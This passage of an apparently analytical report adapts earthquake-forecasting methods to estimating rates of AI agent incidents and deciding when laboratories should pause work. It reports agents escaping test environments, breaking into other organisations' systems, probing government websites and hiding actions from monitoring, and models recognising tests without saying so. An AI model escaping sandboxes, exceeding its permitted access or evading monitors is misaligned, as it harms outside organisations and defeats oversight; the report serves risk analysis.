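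For AI, the nearest equivalent of injection volume is the number of agent runs and the conditions they run under. A laboratory knows both before any incident happens, so it could raise its expected number of incidents on the day it doubles its runs. This is an inference from Oklahoma, and it is weaker for AI because scientists can model how injected water raises pressure on faults, but nobody has a tested formula that links agent runs to serious incidents.

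### Updating a rate from a few incidents

A laboratory will usually have only a few incidents from which to estimate a rate. A standard way to revise a rate with so little data is to combine a Poisson model of incident counts with a gamma prior. The Poisson model assumes that incidents happen independently at a constant rate per run. The prior is a probability distribution that describes how unsure analysts are about that rate before they see the new data. Its two parameters, a and b, work like an imaginary past record of a incidents in b runs, so the starting estimate is a/b.

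The update itself is only addition. If a review finds n incidents in T runs, a becomes a + n and b becomes b + T, and the new estimate is

(a + n) / (b + T)

Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests found three incidents in 141,006 runs. These figures alone give a rate of 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 6.2. The interval is wide because there were only three incidents.

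Now suppose analysts had expected about 1 incident per 100,000 runs before the review, and were as sure of it as if they had seen one incident in 100,000 runs. Then a is 1 and b is 100,000. After the review, a is 4 and b is 241,006, so the estimate is 1.7 per 100,000. The chance of at least one incident in the next 10,000 runs is about 15%. If another 141,006 runs then pass without an incident, a stays at 4, b rises to 382,012, and the estimate drops to 1.0 per 100,000.

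The answer depends on the prior, as three invented examples show:

| View before the review | Equivalent past record | Estimate per 100,000 runs before | Estimate after, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 per 100,000, held loosely | 1 incident in 100,000 runs | 1.0 | 1.7 (0.5 to 3.6) |
| About 1 per 100,000, held firmly | 10 incidents in 1,000,000 runs | 1.0 | 1.1 (0.6 to 1.8) |
| About 0.1 per 100,000 | 1 incident in 1,000,000 runs | 0.1 | 0.35 (0.1 to 0.8) |

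The lowest final estimate, in the last row, deserves the least trust. That row's prior implied only about a 0.2% chance of finding three or more incidents. When data are that surprising, analysts should suspect the prior, as Llenos and Michael did when their model had forecast three earthquakes and 100 occurred.

No expert panel or forecasting group appears to have published an estimate of serious incidents per agent run that could serve as a prior. Laboratories will have to build a prior from their own tests, and they should publish the result under more than one prior so that readers can see how much the choice of prior matters.

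The formula also gives old data the same weight as new data, so its estimate can be badly wrong when the rate has changed. If seismologists had started with Oklahoma's 40 earthquakes in 34 years and added the 100 from 2009 to 2011, they would have estimated about 3.8 a year, when the recent rate was about 34. One remedy is to give the old record less weight. Counting it at a tenth of its weight (4 earthquakes in 3.4 years) would have raised the estimate to about 16. USGS goes further by relying on the latest year and nearly ignoring older data. An AI laboratory could reduce the weight of its old record whenever it changes its model or test environment, though how far to reduce it is a matter of judgement.

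### Incidents per what?

The figure of 2.1 per 100,000 depends on what Anthropic counted. Its three incidents took place in six runs, and counting runs instead of incidents gives 4.3 per 100,000. Earthquake rates vary even more with such choices. *Space-time earthquake rate models for one-year hazard forecasts in Oklahoma* reports that choosing whether and how to remove aftershocks can change an estimated rate by a factor of 10 to 20. Simple counts also differ. For 2017, the state survey counted 302 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in Oklahoma, while *2018 one‐year seismic hazard forecast for the central and eastern United States* (Petersen, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) reports 429.

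The choice of runs to divide by matters more. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were all those in which its models could have obtained internet access, but the incidents all involved Irregular's misconfigured test environments. If 5,000 of the runs had used such environments, to invent a figure, the rate would be 60 per 100,000 in those runs and zero in the rest. A forecaster should use the overall rate if future tests will have the same mix of sound and faulty environments. That rate is too high if Irregular has fixed the fault, and far too low if someone leaves a connection open again.

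Forkast reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. That is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate per run. The institute deliberately allowed internet access and counted a wider range of actions, and 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Both figures are correct, but pooling them would give a rate that describes neither kind of test.

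Companies also use smaller units. In a document on a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that a category of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses). An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one run. If a run contained 200 and each had an independent 0.01% chance of an unwanted action, about 2% of runs would include one. The run is probably the best unit for a public estimate, because multiplying the rate per run by the number of runs planned for the forecast window gives the expected number of incidents.

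### Treating incident reports like cases of a disease

Analysts outside the laboratories seldom know the number of runs. They have databases of reported incidents, and the number of reports is the product of three things: how much people use the systems, how often use causes harm, and what share of harmful incidents gets reported. If use doubles and the share reported rises by half, reports triple even though the systems are as safe as before. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the same three factors and proposes estimating trends in harm and exposure separately.

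Epidemiologists have long had this problem with reported cases of disease. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) use epidemiological methods to sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases. In order, the phases are no recorded cases, rare cases, rapid growth, a steady high level without effective controls, a lower level with controls, and rare cases under control.

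The researchers first tried the method on driverless cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. They compared this official record with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news reports. The two were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). The researchers also used a classification rule to assign each month a phase from each source. The phases agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

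The number of incidents in the database stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. However, the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no change in safety.

The researchers learned more from the database by reading the reports. They used the locations and dates of incidents to identify the arrival of Waymo's cars in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. They had also analysed the official record for the paper, so this was not a blind test.

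There is no official record of deepfake incidents to check against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025, using Google searches to adjust for public attention. They measured exposure by the number of people who had bookmarked eight programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted level of risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed higher for all 43 months that followed. In the driverless car data, by contrast, spikes after fatal accidents in 2016 and 2018 faded within 6 to 12 months.

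A forecaster would treat the car spikes as temporary excess risk and the deepfake rise as a new base rate. The deepfake result held when the researchers varied their settings, but bookmarks are a poor measure of how many deepfakes people make. If use grew faster than bookmarks, some of the apparent rise in risk was due to greater exposure.

AI agents have no equivalent of California's mileage and collision reports. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that AI incident reporting has no agreed standards, so even figures companies publish voluntarily may not be comparable.

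### Which signals deserve most weight

Analysts will often have to judge new evidence before they can count anything. The ranking below is an untested proposal. It lists first the signals that should usually change the base rate most and are hardest to explain away.

| Rank | Signal | Why it matters | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A safeguard that analysts thought sound fails | Every estimate that relied on it was too low | OpenAI's agents get out of a test environment meant to be isolated |
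| 2 | The same failure appears in unrelated systems | The cause is probably widespread | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic overstep in separately run tests |
| 3 | Exposure or capability jumps | More incidents are likely even before any occur | Meta's agent system Muse passes four million users |
| 4 | A new kind of failure occurs | The old estimate probably left it out | Hundreds of agents organise an attack through a message board |
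| 5 | Near misses occur | They are evidence of risk, but few become serious | Agents try and fail to hack a US government website |
| 6 | Newer models behave differently in tests | The results concern the latest models, but may not hold outside tests | The newest of the three models in Anthropic's incidents stops once it concludes that its target is real |

The failure of a trusted safeguard comes first because analysts usually multiply by its assumed reliability when they estimate risk. Suppose they think there is a 95% chance that a safeguard is sound and lets through 0.1% of attempts, and a 5% chance that it is weak and lets through 20%. They would then expect 1.1% of attempts to succeed. If the first attempt they observe succeeds, the chance that the safeguard is weak rises to 91%, and they should expect 18% of later attempts to succeed, about 17 times their original estimate.

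When several systems fail in the same way, analysts have to check that the systems are unrelated. The Anthropic, Meta and Google break-ins all happened in Irregular's tests, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three for the industry-wide base rate.

A large increase in exposure, meaning the number of runs, could rank first among the evidence for changing the base rate. If the risk per run stays the same, ten times as many runs means ten times as many expected incidents. Matias and Zhang report that developers had already released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. Capability can also change the risk per run, and a demonstration can raise the estimate without an actual attack. Matias and Zhang's memo also describes a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026, in which freely available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as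 it spread.

The first occurrence of a new kind of failure shows that its rate is above zero but gives little information about how high it is. After one event in 100,000 runs, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000, so the upper bound is about 200 times the lower. Analysts should add a separate entry for the new failure and expect to revise it often.

Near misses are useful if analysts know how often similar events become serious incidents. Ortutay reports that the research laboratory Transluce found that OpenAI's agents had apparently tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. Five failed attempts like this would count as about half an incident in the gamma formula if one in ten such attempts succeeded, but only a twentieth if one in a hundred did. Until someone measures the ratio, near misses should change the estimate only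 modestly.

### Better test results from newer models

Tests of newer models are the main evidence that could lower the base rate. For example, one model might use passwords or files from outside its test environment in 40% of scenarios, and the next version in only 4% (these figures are invented).

The newer model may only have become better at recognising tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when models were made less aware of a test and decreased when they were made more aware. If the newer model in the example recognised 90% of the scenarios as tests and never overstepped in those, it would score 4% overall even if it still overstepped in 40% of the scenarios it took to be real. Models may also recognise a test without disclosing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude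 Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model's behaviour when it believes its target is real is better evidence, but there is little of it. In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model stopped once it had concluded that its target was real. Recognising a test cannot explain this, because the model stopped when it decided that it was not attacking a simulation. But this happened in a single run.

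A forecaster can allow for this doubt by averaging the risk over both possibilities, weighted by their probability. If there is a 50% chance that the tenfold fall in the example carries over to real use and a 50% chance that nothing has changed, the estimated risk from this behaviour should drop by a little under half. Even if the forecaster is 90% sure that the fall carries over, the estimate should drop only about fivefold, because the 10% chance that nothing has changed accounts for more than half of the remaining risk.

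### Signals that should move the estimate little

Media attention is very weak evidence about risk, partly because many articles can come from one source. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in an informal blog post. Four days later, *The Guardian* called the post a study in a headline. A forecaster who treated the post and the article as separate evidence would have counted the same claim twice.

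A growing database is also weak evidence of a higher base rate. The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026. But one of the cases added that September was the 2022 arrest of a Kansas police officer. Analysts should sort cases by when they happened before drawing any trend.

More searching does not make incidents more likely, but it can show that an earlier estimate was too low. Before its review, Anthropic knew of no break-ins from these tests, and the first two organisations it reached had not noticed them. The base rate should be calculated as incidents per run searched. If Anthropic reviewed another 141,006 runs from the same period and found three more incidents, its total would double, but the rate would stay at 2.1 per 100,000 and analysts would be more confident in it.

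### When European rules call for a new assessment

Some developers have already agreed to revise their risk assessments after certain kinds of event. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains voluntary commitments for developers whose models could pose risks on a large scale. Developers can use it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each model, a signatory gives regulators a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined this explanation. The Code gives five examples, most of which correspond to signals in the ranking:

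| Grounds for an update in the Code | Closest signal |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed in advance has come about | Any threshold the developer chose |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially | Capability, or measured behaviour |
| People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways | Exposure |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | Incidents and near misses |
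| New developments suggest that earlier tests or assessments were materially inaccurate | Failed safeguards, or models that recognise tests |

Because the wording includes a "similar" model, one company's incident can oblige another to re-examine its own model. One of Anthropic's three incidents involved an internal research model that was not on the market, but it could still be grounds for updating the report on a similar model that customers already use.

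An update must be based on a full new risk assessment. The Code sets no fixed deadline for an update after an incident, only a "reasonable amount of time". If the developer itself changes a model, however, it must finish the update before the changed version goes on the market. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months even if nothing has gone wrong, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities and behaviour have not changed. It must separately review its overall safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if incidents or near misses suggest that the risks from one of its models are no longer acceptable.

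Developers can use the first row of the table to connect these duties to a numerical base rate. The Code requires them to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their explanation would no longer hold. One condition could be a rate above a set limit, such as 2 break-ins per 100,000 test runs. The developer would also have to state how sure it must be that the rate has passed that limit. With the loosely held prior from the earlier example, Anthropic's three incidents give an estimate of 1.7 per 100,000, which is below the limit, but there is a 29% chance that the true rate is above it.

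## When a small probability justifies action

A forecast can be accurate and still leave people unsure what to do. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reports that the southern end of California's San Andreas fault is thought to rupture every 250 to 300 years on average, or about a 0.007% chance in an ordinary week. If small earthquakes nearby raised that chance a hundredfold, it would still be about 0.7%. An AI laboratory has the same problem if an incident raises its weekly risk from 0.1% to 1%. Whether 1% is high enough to act on depends on the action's drawbacks and how much harm it would prevent.

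### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if an incident happened. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who does not take it loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth its cost when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

In an invented example, a serious incident would cost $200 million. Extra monitoring costs $200,000 a week and would let staff stop half of incidents before they did harm, saving an average of $100 million per incident. Halting all training costs $20 million a week and prevents every incident during the halt.

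| Measure | Weekly cost | Average loss avoided per incident | Worth its cost when the weekly risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | $0.2 million | $100 million | 0.2% |
| Halt in training | $20 million | $200 million | 10% |

At the ordinary risk of 0.1% a week, neither measure is worthwhile. At 1% a week, monitoring costs $200,000 and saves $1 million on average, while the halt costs $20 million and saves $2 million on average. The laboratory should therefore monitor more closely but keep training.

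The monitoring cost is plausible. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in August 2026 uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. At that rate, $200,000 would pay for monitoring $1 million of model use.

Woo applies the same reasoning to earthquakes in *Public Engagement in Operational Earthquake Forecasting*. Risk analysts can be confident that some precautions are justified even though seismologists cannot be at all confident that a damaging earthquake is imminent.

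### Losses that are hard to price

The rule depends on an accurate figure for L, and a laboratory may choose too low a figure because other people bear much of the loss. If the laboratory in the example counts only the tenth of the damage that it would pay for itself, its threshold for extra monitoring rises from 0.2% to 2%. It would then decline to monitor at a risk of 1%, although monitoring would save five times its cost when everyone's losses are counted.

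Some losses have no agreed price, such as deaths or a permanent loss of control over an AI system. If a halt costs $20 million and estimates of L range from $200 million to $20 billion, the threshold for halting ranges from 10% to 0.1%, which is too wide to settle the decision. Decision-makers can instead calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify the halt. At a risk of 1%, the halt is worthwhile if it would avoid a loss of more than $2 billion. People may find it easier to debate whether an incident could be that bad than to agree on a price.

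Treating the loss as unlimited does not help, because any probability above zero would then justify any expense, in ordinary weeks as well as dangerous ones. The rule also uses averages, so a 1% chance of losing $200 million counts the same as a certain loss of $2 million, though only the larger loss might bankrupt a company. Woo sees some scope for the precautionary principle, which says that possible grave harm can justify action before there is firm evidence, but also wants decisions to be rational, fair and defensible.

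### Should precautions change from week to week?

In 2014 the seismologists Kelin Wang and Garry Rogers argued that earthquake preparedness should not fluctuate by the day or week. Wang later told the Los Angeles Times that forecasters were describing an increase "from 'practically impossible' to 'extremely unlikely'". That reasonably describes a rise from 0.007% to 0.7%.

If the southern San Andreas ruptures about every 275 years, the chance of a rupture in the next 50 years is about 17%, far more than the 0.7% chance during one week of raised risk. Strengthening a building takes longer than a week, but it protects people throughout those 50 years. Woo notes that most major earthquakes come without any observed warning signs, so a household that stored water only during official advisories would usually have none stored when an earthquake struck.

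*Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques* (2014) summarises a reply by Jordan, Marzocchi and two colleagues to critics who had called such forecasts ineffective, distracting and dangerous. The four argued that people deserve to know about large changes in earthquake probabilities when they decide how to live with the threat, and that critics who feared panic or fatigue underestimated the public. In the reply itself, they describe forecasts as an aid to decisions that people and organisations "must continually make", on time scales from days to decades. They want short-term forecasts to accompany long-term ones, so they do not dispute the need for permanent preparation.

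Under the cost-loss rule, a rise in weekly risk from 0.007% to 0.7% changes the right decision only for precautions whose threshold lies between those two figures. Precautions with lower thresholds are justified every week, and those with higher thresholds are not justified even in the dangerous week, so Wang and Rogers are right about everything outside that range. The range includes steps such as parking fire engines outdoors for a few days in case the station collapses. When Japan's weather agency judges that a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough, off the country's Pacific coast, is relatively more likely than usual, Japan asks people to take similarly modest steps, such as reviewing their preparations and being ready to leave at once if the earthquake comes.

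### When the developer can remove the cause

The case for permanent protection also applies well to AI. Isolated test environments and routine monitoring are the equivalent of strong buildings, and a laboratory that can afford them at the ordinary level of risk should keep them on permanently. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, not only in the weeks after an incident.

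The objection to short-term action is weaker for AI. People who live near a fault can only reduce the damage from an earthquake, whereas a developer can make an incident less likely. A halt in training may be worth far more than its value in the one-week calculation, because it can give staff time to make a lasting repair.

Suppose the risk in the earlier example stays at 1% a week until someone repairs the flaw behind the incident, and then returns to 0.1%. A two-week halt costs $40 million and allows a repair that would otherwise take half a year. The benefit depends on how likely the repair is to work and whether staff really need the halt to make it:

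| Situation | Incidents avoided, on average | Loss avoided | Worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair needs the halt and is certain to work | 0.24 | $47 million | Yes |
| The repair needs the halt and has a 60% chance of working | 0.15 | $30 million | No |
| Staff could make the same repair in two weeks without a halt | 0.02 | $4 million | No |

Jordan and colleagues' point that people have to decide anyway applies to developers too. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, it made a judgement about the risk, whether or not anyone had estimated it. If restarting a day earlier was worth $1 million and an escape would cost $200 million (both figures are invented), the restart made sense only if the chance of an escape that day was below 0.5%. Staff who had to write down that the chance was below 0.5% might have realised that they could not defend the claim.

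Other organisations cannot repair a laboratory's flaw, so their position is much like that of people near an earthquake fault. They can take simple precautions, such as replacing exposed passwords of the kind the agents used in July. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

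### Agreeing on actions in advance

A laboratory can work out a threshold for each possible response before anything goes wrong. The table continues the $200 million example with further invented costs. Each measure's benefit includes only the loss that the measures above it would not prevent.

| Measure | Weekly cost | Further loss avoided per incident | Worth adding when the weekly risk is above |
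|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | $0.2 million | $100 million | 0.2% |
| Cutting affected tests off from the internet | $1 million | $50 million | 2% |
| Pausing affected tests | $2 million | $40 million | 5% |
| Halting all training | $20 million | $10 million | Never |

On its own, the halt was worthwhile if the probability of an incident was above 10%. Once the cheaper measures are in place, the halt costs more than all the loss that remains. But if an incident would cost $20 billion, every threshold falls by a factor of 100, and adding a full halt to the cheaper measures is worthwhile above 2%.

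Agreeing on the thresholds early matters because after an incident people have little time and strong reasons to carry on. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a test in which agents were misusing a server. OpenAI has since begun writing rules that match each level of severity with a response. During training, staff might contain the problem immediately, correct it while the run continues or correct it before the next run. The levels depend on how bad the observed behaviour is, which is a guide to the possible loss. A laboratory could combine them with a forecast of how probable that loss is.

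The people who estimate the risk should not also decide what to do about it. In California, a scientific council estimates the probability that a similar or larger earthquake will follow within three to five days, and the state's emergency office sends that assessment to local authorities with recommended actions (Snopes, 2016). One estimate can serve people who face very different consequences from acting or waiting. At a risk of 1%, a fire service may sensibly move its engines while a factory next door stays open.

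The division also protects the estimate, because an analyst who knows that a figure of 5% will stop an important test may feel pressure to report 4.9%. Woo suggests that risk analysts should act as intermediaries between seismologists and the people who use the forecasts, because the analysts understand both the probabilities and the costs of acting.

OpenAI already has a partial division of this kind. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A board committee oversees the process. However, the group's members work for the company that would lose money from a halt.

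### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI had paused risky work before the Hugging Face incident became public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company stopped internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Staff restored limited access once they had new tests, better monitoring and more control for users.

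Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Axios reports that OpenAI first announced a pause in some work in early August because of Astra's possible hacking ability.

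In August the company also set a time limit for responding to severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

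On 20 September an agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. By OpenAI's account, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company considered the escape less serious than the earlier incidents, but five days later it announced that it had paused training, testing and tool use for its newest models. Customers could still use its public products. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run, even though it already penalised escapes, and to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model within its task.

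OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Ortutay reports that on 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns.

Before restarting training, OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

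### Which conditions could have had a number

OpenAI's published conditions for these steps contain no probabilities, but most of them could. The figures in the last column are only illustrations:

| Step | OpenAI's condition or reason | Possible numerical condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing activity after a severe alert | Staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Pause if the chance of a real breach is above 1 in 4,000 |
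| Starting the largest planned training run | Smaller runs provide more evidence that models behave as intended and that safeguards work | Start when the estimated rate of escapes is below 1 in 100,000 agent runs |
| Resuming training after the September pause | The company is confident in its additional safeguards | Resume when the estimated chance of another escape within a month is below 1% |
| Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers had safety concerns | Release when unauthorised actions in tests fall below a set rate |

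The 30-minute limit is already close to a probability rule. If a short pause costs $50,000 and a real breach would cost $200 million, staff should pause whenever the chance of a breach is above 1 in 4,000. Telling them to pause unless they can rule out a breach has almost the same effect, without requiring them to calculate anything during an emergency. But the rule works only if the monitoring system raises an alert. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

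The large training run is the decision for which the company could best state a probability, because it had weeks to gather evidence. To be 95% sure that the rate of escapes is below 1 in 100,000, staff would need about 300,000 agent runs without an escape. That number is realistic for a company that launched tens of thousands of agents on its July tests. The result would still be uncertain, because a larger model might behave differently from those in the smaller runs.

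"Confident" is the hardest condition to put a number on. The agents' success in finding flaws before the October restart could mean that few were left, or that there were many to find. A laboratory could roughly estimate how many remain by having two teams search independently and comparing their results. If each team finds ten flaws and five are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of 20. The two teams have found 15 between them, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easiest flaws. If the teams find none of the same flaws, the method gives no upper limit on how many remain, and the laboratory has little basis for confidence.

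## How to word the estimate

When a developer says only that it is "confident" in its safeguards, outsiders have to guess how confident. But people may misunderstand the risk even when they are given a number. In April 2016, after an earthquake in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, the country's weather agency announced a percentage and a time period, but one word in the announcement may have made it much less effective.

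### The word "aftershock" in Kumamoto

The first Kumamoto earthquake, of magnitude 6.5, struck on the evening of 14 April 2016. The next day, the government's earthquake committee described the activity as a mainshock followed by aftershocks (Hirata, 2016, *The 2016 Kumamoto Earthquake and Japanese Seismic Activity*). That afternoon, the weather agency announced a 20% chance that an aftershock within three days would shake some areas at level "6 lower" or above on Japan's intensity scale. People have difficulty standing at 6 lower, and the highest level is 7. About ten hours after the announcement, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck the same area, and the shaking reached level 7.

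In a conference abstract on aftershock forecasting, Hirata and Kimura (2017) describe the announced probability as 3,000 times the usual one. They suggest that it may still have reassured people, because many took "aftershock" to mean that the next earthquake would be smaller. If the multiple and the 20% refer to the same shaking, the usual chance over three days was about 1 in 15,000.

Because the agency's method ignored larger earthquakes, a different word would not have been enough to correct the forecast.

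People decided where to sleep partly by what they expected to happen next. In Mashiki, the worst-hit town, collapsing buildings killed 7 people in the first earthquake and 12 in the second. Nakashima and Okada (2017) estimate that the total would have been about 45 if nobody had left home between the two. They add that people who evacuate tend to return home as time passes.

*New Japanese Guidelines for the Information of the Prospect of Seismic Activity* (Kamaya, Takeda and Hashimoto, 2017) summarises the guidelines that the government committee published in August 2016. In its warnings, the agency now writes "earthquake" instead of "aftershock". For about a week after a large earthquake, it gives no probability and tells people to be ready for shaking as strong as they have just felt. It also mentions any past cases in which one large earthquake closely followed another in the area, and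 any active faults nearby. If the activity continues after a week, the agency gives the current probability as a multiple of the probability just after the largest earthquake, and as a multiple of the probability before the sequence began.

The US Geological Survey still calls its product an aftershock forecast but tells readers prominently that a larger earthquake could follow. It is unclear whether this works better than dropping the word "aftershock".

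Phrases AI laboratories use, such as "isolated incident", "residual risk" and "follow-on activity", suggest that the worst is over, as "aftershock" does. "Another incident, which could be more serious" avoids that suggestion. This is an inference from the Kumamoto earthquakes, and nobody knows how strongly such phrases affect readers of an AI company's announcement.

### The American and New Zealand formats

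USGS developed a standard template for its forecasts between 2016 and 2018, according to *Stop the Presses* (2020), a study of how the media used the forecasts. The template separates what most people need from what specialists need. According to USGS, the opening page is written in plain language and starts by warning that larger earthquakes could follow and that aftershocks will continue for some time. Safety advice comes next, followed by a short summary of the forecast, an account of what has happened so far, and the main figures.

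A second page has two tables. One gives the probability of at least one aftershock above each magnitude in the next day, week, month and year, and the other gives the likely number of aftershocks as a range. A third page lists the model and its settings. Each forecast shows when USGS released it and when the next update is due. USGS updates a forecast 75 times in the first year, mostly automatically, according to *An interactive viewer to improve operational aftershock forecasts*.

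An AI forecast should print small numbers rather than replace them with a symbol. When USGS considers any aftershock of a given size unlikely in a period, its table of numbers shows an asterisk, which means "possible but with a low probability". A table of serious AI incidents might consist almost entirely of asterisks, and it would look the same whether the weekly risk was 0.1% or 1%.

The format has several layers because readers want different things. *What's new and what's next in aftershock forecasting* (van der Elst, Field and colleagues, 2018), by USGS scientists, lists the main groups. The public wants to know what to expect and what is normal. Rescue teams want to know whether it is safe to work, and disaster agencies need realistic scenarios to decide where to park their trucks. Scientists want forecasts that they can test later.

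*Communicating Aftershock Forecasts for Situational Awareness During Humanitarian Response* (van der Elst, McBride and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving forecasts to humanitarian workers abroad in tiers, so that they can stop reading once they have what they need. The later tiers include a picture that summarises the risk over several periods, a text with the possible numbers of aftershocks, and a map of the chance of damaging shaking. The map comes last, although the researchers think it could come first if they found a good way to explain it. *Visual Communication of Aftershock Forecasts Driven by User Needs* describes workshops on such pictures and maps that USGS held in 2023 with emergency managers, engineers, firefighters and others.

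New Zealand published probability tables during the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011. After the Kaikōura earthquake of 2016, its forecasters used tables, maps and written scenarios, the three formats that *Forecasting for a fractured land* (2020) examines. Each scenario described what might happen over the following weeks and had a probability and a verbal label. The scenarios ranged from the most likely, in which aftershocks continued to decline, to the least likely, in which an earthquake larger than the first one struck.

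A scenario can describe what an event would be like, which a table cannot do. An AI laboratory could write three for the month after an incident. In the first, the repair holds; in the second, agents enter another organisation's systems in the same way, but without disrupting services that people depend on; and in the third, their entry does disrupt such services. The scenarios should not overlap, and their probabilities should add up to 100%. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the second scenario includes the third.

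Curry reports that surveys of people who had used aftershock forecasts led to changes in the American forecasts after earthquakes in Alaska in 2018, California in 2019 and Puerto Rico in 2020. Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations to prepare after the 2013 Cook Strait Earthquake*, surveyed residents of six coastal suburbs of Wellington after two earthquakes of similar size struck within four weeks. People were more worried after the first earthquake than after the whole sequence, so the researchers concluded that there is only a limited time to prompt people to prepare. They recommend building the message around the effects that worried people most.

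In their review of earlier research, they also note that people tend to discount the danger of a disaster more if they experienced only mild effects than if they experienced severe ones, apparently because they mistake the small effects they saw for the full size of the event. After a near miss, when an AI incident did little visible damage, the forecaster may need to explain why, including whether a safeguard or luck limited the damage.

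Mizrahi and colleagues consulted 20 forecasting experts, who agreed that forecasters should develop their announcements with the people who will use them. A laboratory could do this before any incident by showing a draft to customers, security staff and journalists and asking what they think it means.

### Multiples and percentages

After an incident, a laboratory could truthfully announce either that the weekly risk has risen tenfold or that it has risen from 0.1% to 1%. The best evidence on how differently people react to these two wordings comes from medicine. Malenka and colleagues (1993), in *The framing effect of relative and absolute risk*, asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective drugs for an imaginary illness. They described one drug's benefit as a relative reduction in risk and the other's as an absolute reduction. About 57% of patients chose the drug described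 in relative terms, and 15% chose the one described in absolute terms.

In 1995 an official British committee warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) puts the increase at from about 1 in 7,000 women to about 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and there were an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Other factors may have contributed, but the committee could easily have published the absolute figures.

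In Kumamoto the multiple of 3,000 apparently failed to alarm people who thought they knew what kind of earthquake was coming. Multiples can therefore mislead in either direction. The simplest remedy is to print the current probability next to the ordinary one, with the same denominator. The wording "10 in 1,000 this week, compared with 1 in 1,000 in an ordinary week" shows both the tenfold rise and the 99% chance that nothing happens. Japan currently gives only multiples after the first week, which leaves out the chance that nothing happens.

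### The length of the window

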